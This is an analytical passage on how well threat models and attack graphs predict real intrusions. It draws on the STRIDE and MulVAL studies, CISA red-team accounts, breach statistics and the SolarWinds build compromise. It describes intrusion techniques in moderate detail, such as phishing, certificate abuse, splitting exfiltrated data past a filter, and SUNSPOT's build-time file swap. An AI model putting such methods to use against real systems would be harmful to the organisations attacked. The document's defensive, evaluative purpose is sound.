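The STRIDE study used students, so its results may not hold for professionals. Scandariato and colleagues reply that students have performed about as well as professionals in some related tasks, such as choosing software requirements, but they accept that this is controversial. A small study suggests that professionals also overlook threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues gave two teams from the car industry, seven people in all, six hours each to analyze the design of a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. One team used ordinary STRIDE. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look only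 for threats to those.

The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team 13, but only 6 appeared on both lists. Together they found 19 threats, so each team missed about a third of the combined list. The capture-recapture method estimates a total of 12 × 13 / 6 = 26, which would mean both teams missed about seven more. That estimate may be too high, because the two methods directed people to different parts of the design and so reduced the overlap.

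The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats. The STRIDE team found only four, all of which the eSTRIDE team also found. Because only one team used each method, the difference could be due to the method or the people. Tuma and colleagues' recordings and reports show how the STRIDE team missed some of the threats. In some places it considered the right part of the design, could think of no attack and moved on, noting in one case that "Repudiation is not a problem." In the terms used for breaches, this is a wrongly excluded path. Fifteen of the team's 27 entries, such as "The phone can be hacked," were too vague to count as correct. One of these entries concerned a high-priority threat for which the eSTRIDE team had worked out a realistic attack.

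Experienced people also overlook threats, but Tuma and colleagues' figures can't be used to measure how much better they are than students. There was no complete answer key for the professionals' work, and they analyzed a different system under a six-hour limit. A company's security team, by contrast, may have years to improve its model and can learn from incidents.

The test systems are unrealistic in the other direction, because they are small and participants receive documents describing how they work, about 50 pages for the newspaper system. A team modelling its own company may have no accurate diagram to start from. It might not know that a supplier's program can read every file on a server, and would then miss that path however carefully it applied the method. *ACSE-Eval* (2025) is a larger and more realistic set of tests, with 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud and a threat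 model by experts for each. These expert models serve as the answer key and may have gaps of their own.

These experiments are weak evidence about intrusions because none of them included an attacker. The STRIDE study counted every overlooked threat equally, regardless of how likely an intruder was to try it, so its recall of 0.36 cannot be used as an estimate of recall for the paths intruders use.

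## Model predictions tested against human attackers

To learn whether attackers follow a model's paths, researchers have to build the model without knowing the outcome and let the attackers choose their own way in. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, did this with MulVAL, one of the better-known academic programs for computing attack graphs. As far as they knew, nobody had tested such a program against observed attacks before.

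The test used a closed network of more than a thousand virtual machines. The targets were 199 of these, owned by eight fictitious organisations. Some organisations had only a few computers, while others had several sub-networks with firewalls between them. The machines ran ordinary office and server software, much of it long unpatched so that the attackers would have vulnerabilities to find. Scripts imitated the staff by sending emails and browsing the web at the pace of real office workers. They also clicked every link and opened every attachment they received.

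MulVAL needs much the same input as Sheyner and Wing's program. Sommestad and Sandström took the machines, sub-networks and users from the test network's setup files, and added the firewall rules. Nexpose, a commercial scanner, listed the flaws on each machine. MulVAL then searched for every way an attacker on the simulated internet could run code on the targets. It found 495,360 paths within a limit of 60 steps.

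In November 2012, two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the network unit of the Swedish armed forces, attacked for 48 hours. They had to find secret keys hidden in the eight organisations, using only public tools and publicly known exploits. They logged 134 attempts to break in and took over 40 machines, gaining full administrator control each time.

| MulVAL's prediction (full control) | Machines | Taken over | Share taken over |
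|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |
| All | 199 | 40 | 20% |

MulVAL predicted 6 of the 40 takeovers, a recall of 15 per cent. Picking 80 of the 199 machines at random would have identified 16 on average (40 × 80 / 199).

MulVAL's precision was 8 per cent, but this probably understates how many of the predicted attacks would have worked, because a machine that survived the two days may still have been vulnerable. Against the 74 machines that MulVAL had flagged and nobody took over, the attackers typically guessed passwords, emailed malware or tried flaws in web applications, and rarely tried a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths. Recall does not have this weakness, because a takeover proves that a machine was vulnerable.

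### Why MulVAL missed 34 machines

Nexpose had failed to report the flaw that the attackers used on each of the 34 machines. The attackers used only seven such flaws, with catalogue numbers dating from 1999 to 2010, so none was new at the time of the test. They used one of these, a Windows flaw from 2008, to compromise 24 of the machines.

Sommestad and Sandström then added the missing flaws by hand and rechecked the predictions. Only 7 of the 34 machines changed to "possible". For the other 27, MulVAL now predicted that an attacker could run code, but only with limited rights. Under MulVAL's rules, a flaw exploited over the network gives an attacker some user's rights, and only a flaw exploited from within the machine gives full control. But all seven flaws could actually give full control immediately. MulVAL's predictions were now correct for 13 machines, but each included a step that the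 attackers did not need, such as a second exploit.

Correcting the privileges as well brought all 40 takeovers into the graph according to the paper's results section, or all but one according to its conclusion. A cruder fix is to leave the privileges uncorrected and count a machine as reachable if an attacker can run code on it with any rights. That also catches all 40, but it flags the vast majority of the 159 other machines too, so an administrator still would not know which machines to repair first.

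Most of these misses are wrongly excluded paths. MulVAL had the machines in its model but classed them as impossible to take over, which could have led an administrator to put off patching them. On three of the 34, MulVAL reported the machine as reachable, but not through the flaw the attackers used, so those paths were absent rather than excluded. MulVAL missed the 2008 flaw because the scanner did not report it and MulVAL's closed-world assumption treats unreported flaws as nonexistent, not because anyone had examined the flaw and judged it harmless.

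An attack graph is more likely to miss a path that depends on several flaws, because the scanner has to find all of them. Sommestad and Sandström cite earlier research in which scanners found only about half of the flaws in a network. If a scanner has a one-half chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, a path that needs three different flaws will appear in full only one time in eight (0.5³). The graph may still show another way to the same machine, but a defender who blocks only that route leaves the missing one open.

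### Objections to the test

Sommestad and Sandström answer several objections, the most serious being that they were really testing the scanner, Nexpose. They partly agree, but MulVAL still missed 27 of the 40 takeovers when given all the flaws, and researchers have promoted attack graphs as useful because a scanner can supply their data automatically. Sommestad and Sandström also expect that Nessus, another leading scanner, would have done about as well.

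Sommestad and Sandström argue that the result should apply to similar programs, which share the same weaknesses. This is convincing for the dependence on scanners, but less so for the error about privileges, which comes from one rule in MulVAL that its developers could change. They suggest guessing the privileges from the impact ratings in public vulnerability databases. The recall of 15 per cent therefore describes one program with one scanner in 2012, and a better rule would have raised it once the data included the flaws.

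Another objection is that an attack graph shows what is possible, however unlikely, so it is unfair to count an attack that nobody carried out as a false alarm. Accepting this would remove the 74 false alarms but not the 34 takeovers that were impossible according to MulVAL. A program built to show the worst case would also have allowed for a network flaw giving full control.

The attackers also did not spread their efforts evenly. They may have spent hours on some machines and dismissed others within seconds. Sommestad and Sandström reply that skilled people presumably look for exploitable flaws within reach, as MulVAL does, and so should have favoured the paths it predicted. Real attackers don't choose at random either. This defends the recall figure well, but it is weaker support for the comparison between 8 and 29 per cent. A single flaw accounted for 24 takeovers, so the 34 misses were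 far from independent of one another. Had the scanner reported that flaw and MulVAL labelled it correctly, the machines marked "impossible" would probably not have been taken over more often than the others. The test shows that the "impossible" label was unreliable, but gives no reason to think that machines with that label are generally in greater danger.

In other respects the conditions favoured MulVAL. The attackers used only known flaws, the kind a scanner looks for, and some of the machines had not been updated for a decade. The description of the network came from the files used to create it, whereas a real company's records may be out of date. The test also left out custom-built software, malware writers and disgruntled employees, all of which could have opened paths that MulVAL had no data on. Errors in the attackers' logs are unlikely to explain the result, because screen recordings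 of half the attackers closely matched their logs.

Sommestad and Sandström recommend expecting less of attack graphs and testing them further. They also suggest ranking the paths, because half a million are too many to read.

### Later tests of attack graphs

Some later research has checked predictions by asking experts. In *From product recommendation to cyber-attack prediction* (2018), five IT experts reviewed six predicted attack paths and broadly agreed with the method's ratings. They knew the system from the inside, but they also had access to the database of machines and flaws, so they could easily have missed any flaw that wasn't in it. Reviewing six predicted paths also cannot show how many others the method failed to predict. The experts remarked that a skilled attacker would try every possible flaw.

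*coreLang validation*, a project at the Swedish technical university KTH, had a broader design. It compared simulated attacks with human experts' assessments, data from penetration-testing training and random guesses. Random guessing is a useful baseline because MulVAL did worse than that in the 2012 exercise.

*The MAL Simulator* (2026) presents a newer program that simulates attacks on a graph, but does not evaluate how well it predicts real attacks. A fair test would need an attacker that behaves the same way in the simulation and on a real network, which is hard to build. Otherwise, a difference in results might come from the attacker rather than the graph. The developers did check one assumption, that false alarms from intrusion detectors are spread evenly across machines and types of attack, and found it wrong.

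The choice of attacker can greatly change the result. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson completed 283 tests in late 2024, running four automated attack programs on the same network of 56 machines. Each program started with access to one workstation and had six hours per test. Lore, a program from the researchers' own agency, gained control of 97 per cent of the machines on average. Caldera gained control of 7 per cent, and Infection Monkey and Deep Exploit gained control of none.

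An attack graph that marked a random half of those 56 machines as reachable would have had a precision of about 97 per cent and a recall of about 50 per cent when scored against Lore. With the same graph and network, its precision would have been about 7 per cent against Caldera and zero against Infection Monkey. This is another reason to treat MulVAL's precision of 8 per cent with caution, since stronger teams, or the same teams with another week, might have taken over many more of the machines it had flagged.

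Stronger attackers can also reveal flaws that a test's builders did not know about. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), AI systems attacked web applications and imitation company networks. They completed a fair share of the tasks and also found vulnerabilities that were not on the benchmark's list. Adamov and colleagues scored threat-modelling tools against 70 known flaws. If the applications also contain unlisted flaws, a tool's real recall could be higher or lower than its score.

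### Risk models that people drafted and then tested

Threat models look much better in industrial case studies. In *Evaluation of the CORAL Approach for Risk-driven Security Testing*, Erdogan, Stølen and Aagedal analysed a web application that companies use to run share schemes for their employees. In CORAL, testers draw the messages that pass between a user and the system, then mark where an attacker could add, change or delete one. They estimate how often each attack would happen and how much harm it would do, and test the worst risks first.

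In one scenario, a user intercepts a request to exercise share options and alters it to reach another part of the system, perhaps an administrator's function. Erdogan and colleagues estimated that someone would alter the request 20 to 50 times a year and that 80 per cent of the altered requests would succeed, giving 16 to 40 incidents a year. A tester could then follow the steps in the diagram to see whether the attack worked.

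The team identified 21 risks and rated 11 of them severe enough to test. Tests of those 11 risks revealed 11 vulnerabilities, while tests of the other 10, run for comparison, revealed only 2. The severe risks had more test cases, 18 against 13, but that explains little of the gap, because the team found about 0.6 vulnerabilities per test for the severe risks and about 0.15 for the others. The ranking therefore seems to have been useful. However, the people who rated the risks also ran the tests, and may have tried harder where they expected to find something. None of the 13 vulnerabilities was in the highest of the three severity classes.

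The client had previously paid for penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission. The client confirmed that 16 of CORAL's 21 risks had also appeared in those tests, that the other 5 were new, and that the team had left out no relevant risk for the features it studied. Erdogan and colleagues never saw the earlier reports, which were confidential, so the apparently perfect recall depends on the client's account. The earlier testers may also have missed the same risks as the team.

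The analysis was also narrow, covering only two features, one for selling shares and one for exercising options. It left out the servers and network because an outside company ran them and was contractually responsible for their security. An intruder could still have reached the share data by attacking that company, much as the intruder in the weights example used a supplier's monitoring program. Under the study's rules, that path would not have counted as a miss.

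*An Evaluation of a Test-driven Security Risk Analysis Method* (Erdogan, Seehusen and Li, 2013) gives a rare example, from an earlier project, of testing that found a vulnerability missing from the model. The team spent eight months on another confidential client's web application. They held workshops with the client's staff, drew up 24 threat scenarios and tested 8 of them over three days. The tests confirmed 7 of the 11 vulnerabilities suspected in relation to those scenarios and found an eighth that nobody had suspected.

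The new vulnerability let an attacker get from a known scenario to a known risk, but the model did not connect the two. Erdogan and colleagues believe that no amount of further analysis would have found it. They still conclude that the model was accurate, because the tests did not change any of its risk levels. That conclusion is too strong, since two-thirds of the scenarios had no test of their own. The team also gave priority to scenarios that were easy to test. They give deceiving employees as an example of an attack that testers might avoid on ethical grounds, so an important human route could stay untested.

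Attack trees drafted by language models have been tested in a similar way. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DefenseWeaver, a system that drafts the trees from detailed descriptions of car components. Regulations require carmakers to do threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Testers followed DefenseWeaver's suggestions on four cars and confirmed 11 practical attack paths, which the manufacturers and suppliers then fixed.

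Some of these paths were specific. In two of the cars, an attacker would pass through the same three components to disable the door controls. DefenseWeaver's proposed path for one car exploited an outdated encryption library on the middle component. The other car had a newer version of the library, so its proposed path used a debugging port and an operating system flaw instead. A generic entry such as "attack the door controller through the entertainment system" would have covered both cars, but an engineer could not have used it to work out what to repair in either.

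But Yang and colleagues' tests on cars could only confirm paths that DefenseWeaver had predicted, because the testers used its trees to decide where to look. The 11 successes do not show how many other ways into the cars it missed. A separate check on drones and ship navigation systems comes closer to measuring recall. DefenseWeaver reproduced every attack path reported in three earlier studies and found no others. As with GPT-5 and VulnBank, though, the underlying language model may have been trained on data that included the answers.

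In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues report a test of threat modelling against real intruders. They taught 25 employees of New York City's cyber defence organisation, which had not used threat modelling before, to identify the asset their work most depended on, list what could disable it and plan defences. The employees proposed 147 measures, about a third of them entirely new to the organisation. In the 120 days after the study, the measures the city adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts. They also led staff to find and fix three previously unknown flaws in public web servers.

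The city had placed the new defences in previous blind spots, so threat modelling probably deserves the credit. However, Stevens and colleagues drew their logs and incident reports only from those defences, so an intruder who came in another way would not appear in the figures. The figures therefore show that the models contained paths worth blocking, but not what share of the paths intruders used were in the models. They also don't show how many of the 541 attempts would have caused harm if nothing had stopped them.

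### Why the results differ

MulVAL predicted 15 per cent of takeovers, while CORAL apparently missed nothing. This difference does not establish that people generally make much better threat models than software does, though they may have had an advantage in these cases. The CORAL team could study how the application behaved and read some of its source code, whereas MulVAL relied on a scanner's list. A human analyst would probably also have known that the 2008 Windows flaw gives full control. But an analyst relying on the same scanner would not have known that the flaw was there, and the STRIDE experiment shows that people can overlook most of a catalogue even with it in front of them.

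Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers ran the tests. In the Swedish exercise, two teams could attack any of 199 machines with any public tool, so they could easily leave the paths MulVAL predicted. The CORAL testers worked from their own diagrams. They could discover that a listed risk was harmless, which would lower the model's precision, but they had much less chance of finding a path the model had missed. Their only outside check on recall was a comparison with earlier penetration tests, and that comparison covered only two features.

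The studies also counted different things. The CORAL team counted weaknesses in an application, most of them minor, while Sommestad and Sandström counted machines under an attacker's full control. Finding a weakness in an application does not necessarily give an attacker a way to the company's data.

A fairer comparison would have one group of attackers target a network that people and software had each already modelled, without showing them either model. The organisers would record every successful path, including those through suppliers and staff, before comparing the paths with the models. None of the studies described here did all of this. The MulVAL test came closest, so it is the best measurement of how an attack graph performs when attackers are free to choose their own paths. Its 15 per cent figure should not be applied to other tools or to trees drawn by hand.

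Researchers could run a cheaper test by taking a published threat model of a product such as cURL or Kubernetes, with a known publication date, and checking whether it listed, excluded or omitted each flaw reported in later years. Adamov and colleagues note that known flaws are an established benchmark for tools that examine code, but that nobody has systematically explored using them to test threat models of a design. Matching flaws to a model can be difficult because a design-level model might list "a malicious server sends malformed data", while the later flaw is a mistake in one line of code. Reported flaws also depend on where people choose to look, and intruders may never use most of them.

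## Red-team exercises and breach statistics

A red team has official permission to attack an organisation as a real intruder would. Its members choose their own way in, like the attackers in the MulVAL test, but they work on a live network with real employees, ageing servers and forgotten files. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such exercises for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and since 2023 it has published accounts of a few. Four of these accounts cover five unnamed organisations.

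CISA does not publish its targets' threat models, so readers have to infer what kind of failure occurred from the route the red team took and from what the defenders knew beforehand, which in one case was a good deal.

### A risk that management had accepted

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a three-month exercise against a critical infrastructure organisation. The team began with no inside knowledge and sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One of them ran two malicious files, but a security program on the computer blocked both and raised an alert, which nobody read. The organisation used two such programs. Outsiders could find out about one from public sources, but the team had not known about or tested against the one that blocked the files.

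The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found an old web server with a known, unpatched flaw. It also found a web shell (a small program that runs whatever commands a visitor sends) that an earlier intruder had left on the server. The organisation's staff thought the intruder was probably a participant in their vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them.

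The team moved from the web server to a shared drive that held hundreds of users' home folders. The organisation had turned off a default protection on this drive to keep a few old systems working, so the team could read every file. The team collected 61 private keys and a plaintext password. About two weeks after getting in, it took over a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions for an organisation's Windows computers.

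The defenders started looking for the red team only after CISA told them about the flaw and the web shell. Over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines. They caught it on one important server because a powerful key was being used at unusual times, but they missed nearly everything it did on Windows machines. Strong passwords also helped, since the team tried to crack 115 service accounts (accounts that programs use to log in) and failed on all of them. It never found a way into the network that held the industrial equipment.

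Some defences worked only against the team's first attempt. A filter probably blocked the team from sending out a gigabyte of mock data at once, but the data got through in 100-megabyte pieces. A threat model that marked this step "impossible" because of the filter would have been wrong.

The organisation's security staff had warned management about the outdated software on the web server, and management had accepted the risk. A participant in the disclosure programme then used the flaw to break in, which persuaded management to support a web application firewall. But the staff left the firewall in monitoring mode, so it did not block attacks. The defenders had therefore identified this path without defending it, and the evidence for this is unusually good because the warning came before the exercise. They did not know about the web shell, however, so that shortcut was probably missing from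 any model they had. They could have found it by inspecting the server once the earlier break-in came to light.

### Phishing past a hardened perimeter

An earlier exercise tested an organisation that did repair the flaws it knew about. The organisation was large, with sites across the United States, and had what CISA (2023) calls a "mature cyber posture". It paid for regular penetration tests and acted on the results. The red team searched more than three million internet addresses for an easy way in and found none, so it turned to phishing.

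The team exchanged emails with some of its seven targets until they trusted it enough to accept an online meeting. Through the meeting page, it got two of them to download and run a malicious file. From one of their computers, the team copied the organisation's directory of users, machines and groups, then searched the data with BloodHound, an open-source mapping tool. The team found several ordinary users with administrator rights on a document server and tricked one of them in a second round of phishing.

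The document server had an unnecessary setting that made it store the login ticket of everyone who connected to it. (The team found the same setting on 52 machines in recent use.) The team made a domain controller connect to the server, captured the controller's ticket and used it to take control of the domain. The team then used the organisation's software for managing staff devices to take over three workstations connected to two sensitive business systems. A second login factor kept the team out of one system, and the team ran out of time before reaching the other.

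The organisation noticed none of this. Near the end, the team carried out 13 actions meant to provoke a response, such as sending out a gigabyte of mock data and creating a new domain administrator account, but ten of them drew no reaction.

The data the team searched amount to a kind of attack graph. Unlike MulVAL's, it came from the organisation's own record of permissions, which the team had read from an ordinary employee's computer. CISA recommends that defenders collect the same data to look for excessive rights and badly configured machines. The organisation could therefore have found the path from the document server to the domain controller, but it is unknown whether it did. If its threat model contained only an entry such as "phishing leads to control of the domain", it covered the path in general terms but did not identify the server or the users whose rights needed to be removed.

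### Into a partner's network

In early 2023 the red team attacked a large federal agency without warning, in an exercise that CISA described in July 2024. The team entered through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team reported the flaw promptly, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch. CISA found that an unknown third party had also exploited the flaw.

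This gave the team control of one group of servers, but it lacked the passwords to move into the agency's Windows network. The team got into that network separately by phishing an employee. It found a file containing readable passwords for several privileged accounts, which a former employee had left in an open folder for IT staff. Nobody had changed the passwords for the two most useful accounts in more than eight years. The agency's identity management system blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, but nobody had enrolled these accounts in it.

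After taking over the agency's Windows domain, the team looked for other organisations whose networks trusted it. The team cracked a weak password at one partner, but the account had too few rights to be useful there. That partner's network was linked to a second partner's, where the team cracked an administrative account's password and gained access to a machine.

CISA notes that regular assessments and audits rarely identify or test paths between organisations, because of network ownership, legal agreements or a lack of openness from vendors. Threat models may well omit these paths too. The second partner could have modelled its own network carefully and still left out an intrusion that began two organisations away.

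The agency also made the kind of assumption that removes branches from a threat model. Its defenders believed their parent body was monitoring Domain Name System (DNS) traffic, so they did not watch it for intruders' communications.

The team stayed in the network for five months, until it announced itself. Security software had quarantined several of its tools, including the first phishing file, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour without the security team knowing. According to CISA, the defenders were used to catching internal red teams that worked in particular ways, and an attacker with different methods got past nearly all their detection rules. An organisation that rehearses only the attacks on its list may get better at stopping only those.

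### Two organisations, similar methods

In August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an account of two simultaneous red-team exercises, one at a government-sector organisation (Organisation A) and one at a water-sector organisation (Organisation B). A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for attacks. In *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, Starks (2026) calls the report a rare public account of the red team's work.

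The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how, at Organisation A, the team found a web application whose built-in accounts still had their default passwords. The team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address, which gave it access to four workstations. It then gained full control of the domain by combining two weak settings. One let any user add machines to the domain, and the other let an ordinary user obtain a digital certificate in someone else's name, including an administrator's. From there, the team reached three sensitive business systems using readable passwords and cloud access keys that never expired.

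The team also read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed, and nobody had. The team's activity had set off low- and medium-severity alerts, but these were lost among thousands of false alarms, many ranked higher. Analysts did look at one genuine alert, about a server used to manage other machines. They could not work out who owned the server and dismissed the alert as a false positive.

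At Organisation B, three employees clicked on malicious links. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that security staff isolated the three computers after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which ended the intrusion. To continue the exercise, Organisation B's IT staff ran the red team's program on an ordinary machine. The team then found a readable password for an account with excessive rights and took over the domain. It also reached a gateway to the network that controls the water equipment, but the gateway could not connect to the internet. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the defenders quarantined the gateway.

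The two takeovers therefore do not count equally. At Organisation A the team got from the internet to control of the domain on its own, while at Organisation B it needed a foothold that the defenders had already denied it. Inside, though, Organisation B had many of the same weaknesses. Its advantage was that its staff noticed the attack, which they could do without predicting the exact email or file. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), written for the water industry, credits knowledge of what normal activity looks like and the authority to act quickly.

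Neither security team kept the attackers out of the cloud. At Organisation B, the red team found a disabled account that owned an application with permission to read and send every employee's email. It switched the account back on and used the application to open the mailboxes from the public internet.

Organisations often restrict where and how their employees can log in. Microsoft offers similar restrictions for software accounts, called Conditional Access for workload identities, but neither organisation used them. According to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026), CISA's red team has never seen any organisation use this feature during an assessment. This may be because many threat models don't include software accounts as a way in, or because the models include them but organisations consider the route unlikely. The second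 explanation fits CISA's conclusion, which Starks reports, that both organisations underestimated cloud risks.

### Familiar attacks and listed paths

Security staff at a large organisation would have recognised most of the steps in these exercises. The team found readable passwords or unprotected keys in files at all five organisations. It broke in through phishing, default passwords and unpatched flaws. eWeek notes that CISA identified no previously unknown software flaw in the 2026 exercises. Both here and in its earlier advisories, CISA labels each step with a technique from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

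That suggests the paths were listed but not defended, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. An organisation that copied all of ATT&CK into its threat model would have "listed" the former employee's password file, because ATT&CK has an entry for credentials stored in files. But the entry does not name the folder, so this path was listed only in general terms until somebody searched there. Only the November 2024 account shows that staff had identified the particular flaw and reported it to management.

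If an organisation's staff already know about a flaw, they need time, money and the authority to repair it. If they know only that such flaws exist, they have to search their own systems, and a longer list of attack types will not help. The partner networks and the forgotten web shell seem to need a third response, which is to check whatever no team considers its own.

Five organisations are also too few to support a percentage, and they are not a random sample. Most asked for the exercise, which may mean that they took security more seriously than others or already suspected a problem. The teams look for the easiest route that works, so an exercise that succeeds through a stolen password shows nothing about harder routes. The accounts from 2023 and 2024 describe no attempt to bribe an employee or tamper with a supplier's product, so they do not show whether the defenders had overlooked those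 routes.

### Yearly counts of how intruders get in

Breach statistics cover far more organisations in far less detail. The best known are in the yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, in which the American telecoms company Verizon combines its own cases with data from investigators, police forces and other companies. According to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026), the 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries over the year to October 2025.

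Verizon (2026) found that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited software flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the previous year's figure as 20 per cent. Stolen credentials, the most common starting point in every previous edition, accounted for 13 per cent, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48 per cent of breaches. That share had already doubled from 15 to 30 per cent in the previous edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

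*M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives figures from investigations by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Exploited flaws were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32 per cent of cases in 2025. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to an employee by phone, came second at 11 per cent. Email phishing fell from 14 to 6 per cent. SecurityWeek reports 9 per cent for stolen credentials and 10 per cent for "prior compromise", where another group had already broken in and passed on its access.

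The two sources give similar figures for exploited flaws, but they categorise breaches differently, and some of the shares overlap. eSecurity Planet also reports that people contributed to 62 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data. A single breach could involve a flaw, a supplier and an employee's mistake, and count towards all three of Verizon's figures. The 62 per cent is not the share of breaches caused by insiders, because an employee who falls for a phishing email contributes to a breach without intending any harm.

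Malicious insiders do not appear among Mandiant's leading entry routes, although Mandiant warns about North Korean IT workers, who obtain remote jobs under false identities. These workers do not need to break in because their employers give them accounts.

The statistics also give some evidence that organisations leave listed paths undefended. CISA keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that intruders are known to have exploited, and it includes the flaw that CISA's team used against the federal agency. Hive Security (2026) reports from Verizon's data that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. A company that leaves such a flaw open cannot reasonably call the attack unforeseeable. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers blame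 slow patching more than AI for the rise in exploited flaws.

But the exploited-flaw category also includes flaws that were on no public list because the software's maker did not know about them when intruders first used them. Customers could have listed those only in general terms. Both Verizon's and Mandiant's categories are so broad that they are little help in judging the quality of any threat model. A tree with five leaves, "exploited flaw", "stolen password", "phishing", "supplier" and "insider", would cover nearly all the breaches in these statistics, but nobody could use it to decide what to repair.

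The entry route is also only the first part of a path. A count of entry routes would include the web server flaw that the team exploited in the November 2024 exercise, but it would omit the keys on the shared drive, which made the rest of the intrusion possible.

### Intrusions that drop out of the counts

These shares include only breaches that someone discovered and traced to an entry route. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Mandiant's percentages cover investigations in which it could identify the entry route. Verizon's chart, reproduced in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), also shows only known routes.

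Counting only explained intrusions skews breach statistics if investigators are more likely to explain some kinds than others. Suppose 80 of 100 intrusions use noisy routes and 20 use quiet ones, and investigators discover and explain 60 of the noisy intrusions but only 2 of the quiet ones. Quiet routes would then account for 20 per cent of intrusions but only about 3 per cent of the cases in the statistics (2 of 62).

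The size of this error is unknown, but Mandiant describes one way it arises. Intruders who used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM stayed in victims' networks for an average of 393 days. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days. By the time such an organisation discovers the intruder, it has typically lost the records of the first 300 days, including the day of entry. The federal agency in CISA's exercise kept some of its logs for only 60 to 90 days, and the red team was in its network for five months.

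Criminals who want a ransom, by contrast, have to make themselves known. In 44 per cent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Spies have no reason to announce themselves. Among the intrusions that were eventually detected, half of those involving espionage or North Korean IT workers had gone unnoticed for at least 122 days, compared with a median of 14 days for all cases.

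CISA's exercises give a rough idea of how many intrusions might never be found. Three of the five organisations did not detect the red team until it announced itself or the exercise ended. If real spies had broken in, taken what they wanted and left, those three breaches might not have appeared in any statistics. The team used ordinary methods there too, including phishing, default passwords and stolen credentials, so an intrusion can go undetected without exotic methods. But the published shares cannot show how many undetected intrusions use exotic methods.

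Ordinary crime also outnumbers espionage among the intrusions that investigators do find. Of the attacker groups Mandiant tracked in 2025, 41 per cent were after money and 16 per cent were spies. Criminals can usually move on when a victim proves difficult, so they have good reason to use cheap methods that work on many companies. A spy who needs a particular company's secrets may have to keep trying there, and may be willing to spend more to get in.

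A company worried mainly about ransomware can reasonably use the yearly shares to decide what to fix first. A company that expects spies can do the same for the common routes, since spies also exploit unpatched servers, but it should not drop a branch from its attack tree just because the statistics contain few examples of it.

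## SolarWinds and other compromises through trusted suppliers

In the weights-file example, an intruder reached the file through a supplier's monitoring program that could install its own updates. The software company SolarWinds sold a similar program, Orion. Companies and government agencies use Orion to help run their networks, so it often has wide access to them. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in Orion's updates and used it to enter customers' networks. Most accounts blame Russia's foreign intelligence service, as Tannenbaum and Rudawski (2025) note in *SolarWinds Dismissed*.

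### From the build server to the customers

Nobody has established how the intruders first got into SolarWinds' own network. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely routes: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and deceiving an employee. It rules out a known flaw that the company had failed to patch.

The date of entry is also uncertain. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) begins its timeline in September 2019. The company later found that the intruders had been inside its development environment and email for at least nine months before October 2019. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) therefore dates the break-in to as early as January 2019.

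The intruders targeted the build, the process that turns source code into the program customers run. In October 2019 they added harmless code to an Orion build to test whether they could do it unnoticed. By late February 2020 they had a specialised tool for adding code to builds. The security company CrowdStrike helped with the investigation, and its analysis, *SUNSPOT*, explains how the tool worked.

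SUNSPOT checked every second whether the build server was compiling Orion. If so, it checked that one source file was the version it expected, saved a copy, and replaced the file with a version containing a backdoor (a hidden way in) called SUNBURST. When the build finished, SUNSPOT put the original file back. The inserted code also switched off compiler warnings about itself, because an odd warning or a failed build would have made the developers investigate. The intruders never altered the source code in SolarWinds' repository, so a programmer reviewing that code would have found nothing wrong.

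SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual. A digital signature lets customers check that an update came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The infected updates passed this check because the intruders had changed the program before SolarWinds signed it.

The company released the infected versions between March and June 2020. Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted* reports that the company later notified about 33,000 Orion customers and estimated that fewer than 18,000 might have had an infected version. The 18,000 figure counts downloads, though news reports often gave it as the number of customers hacked. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the intruders. From a sample of internet traffic records, SolarWinds estimates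 that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers, which is fewer than one in 180 if 18,000 downloaded the update.

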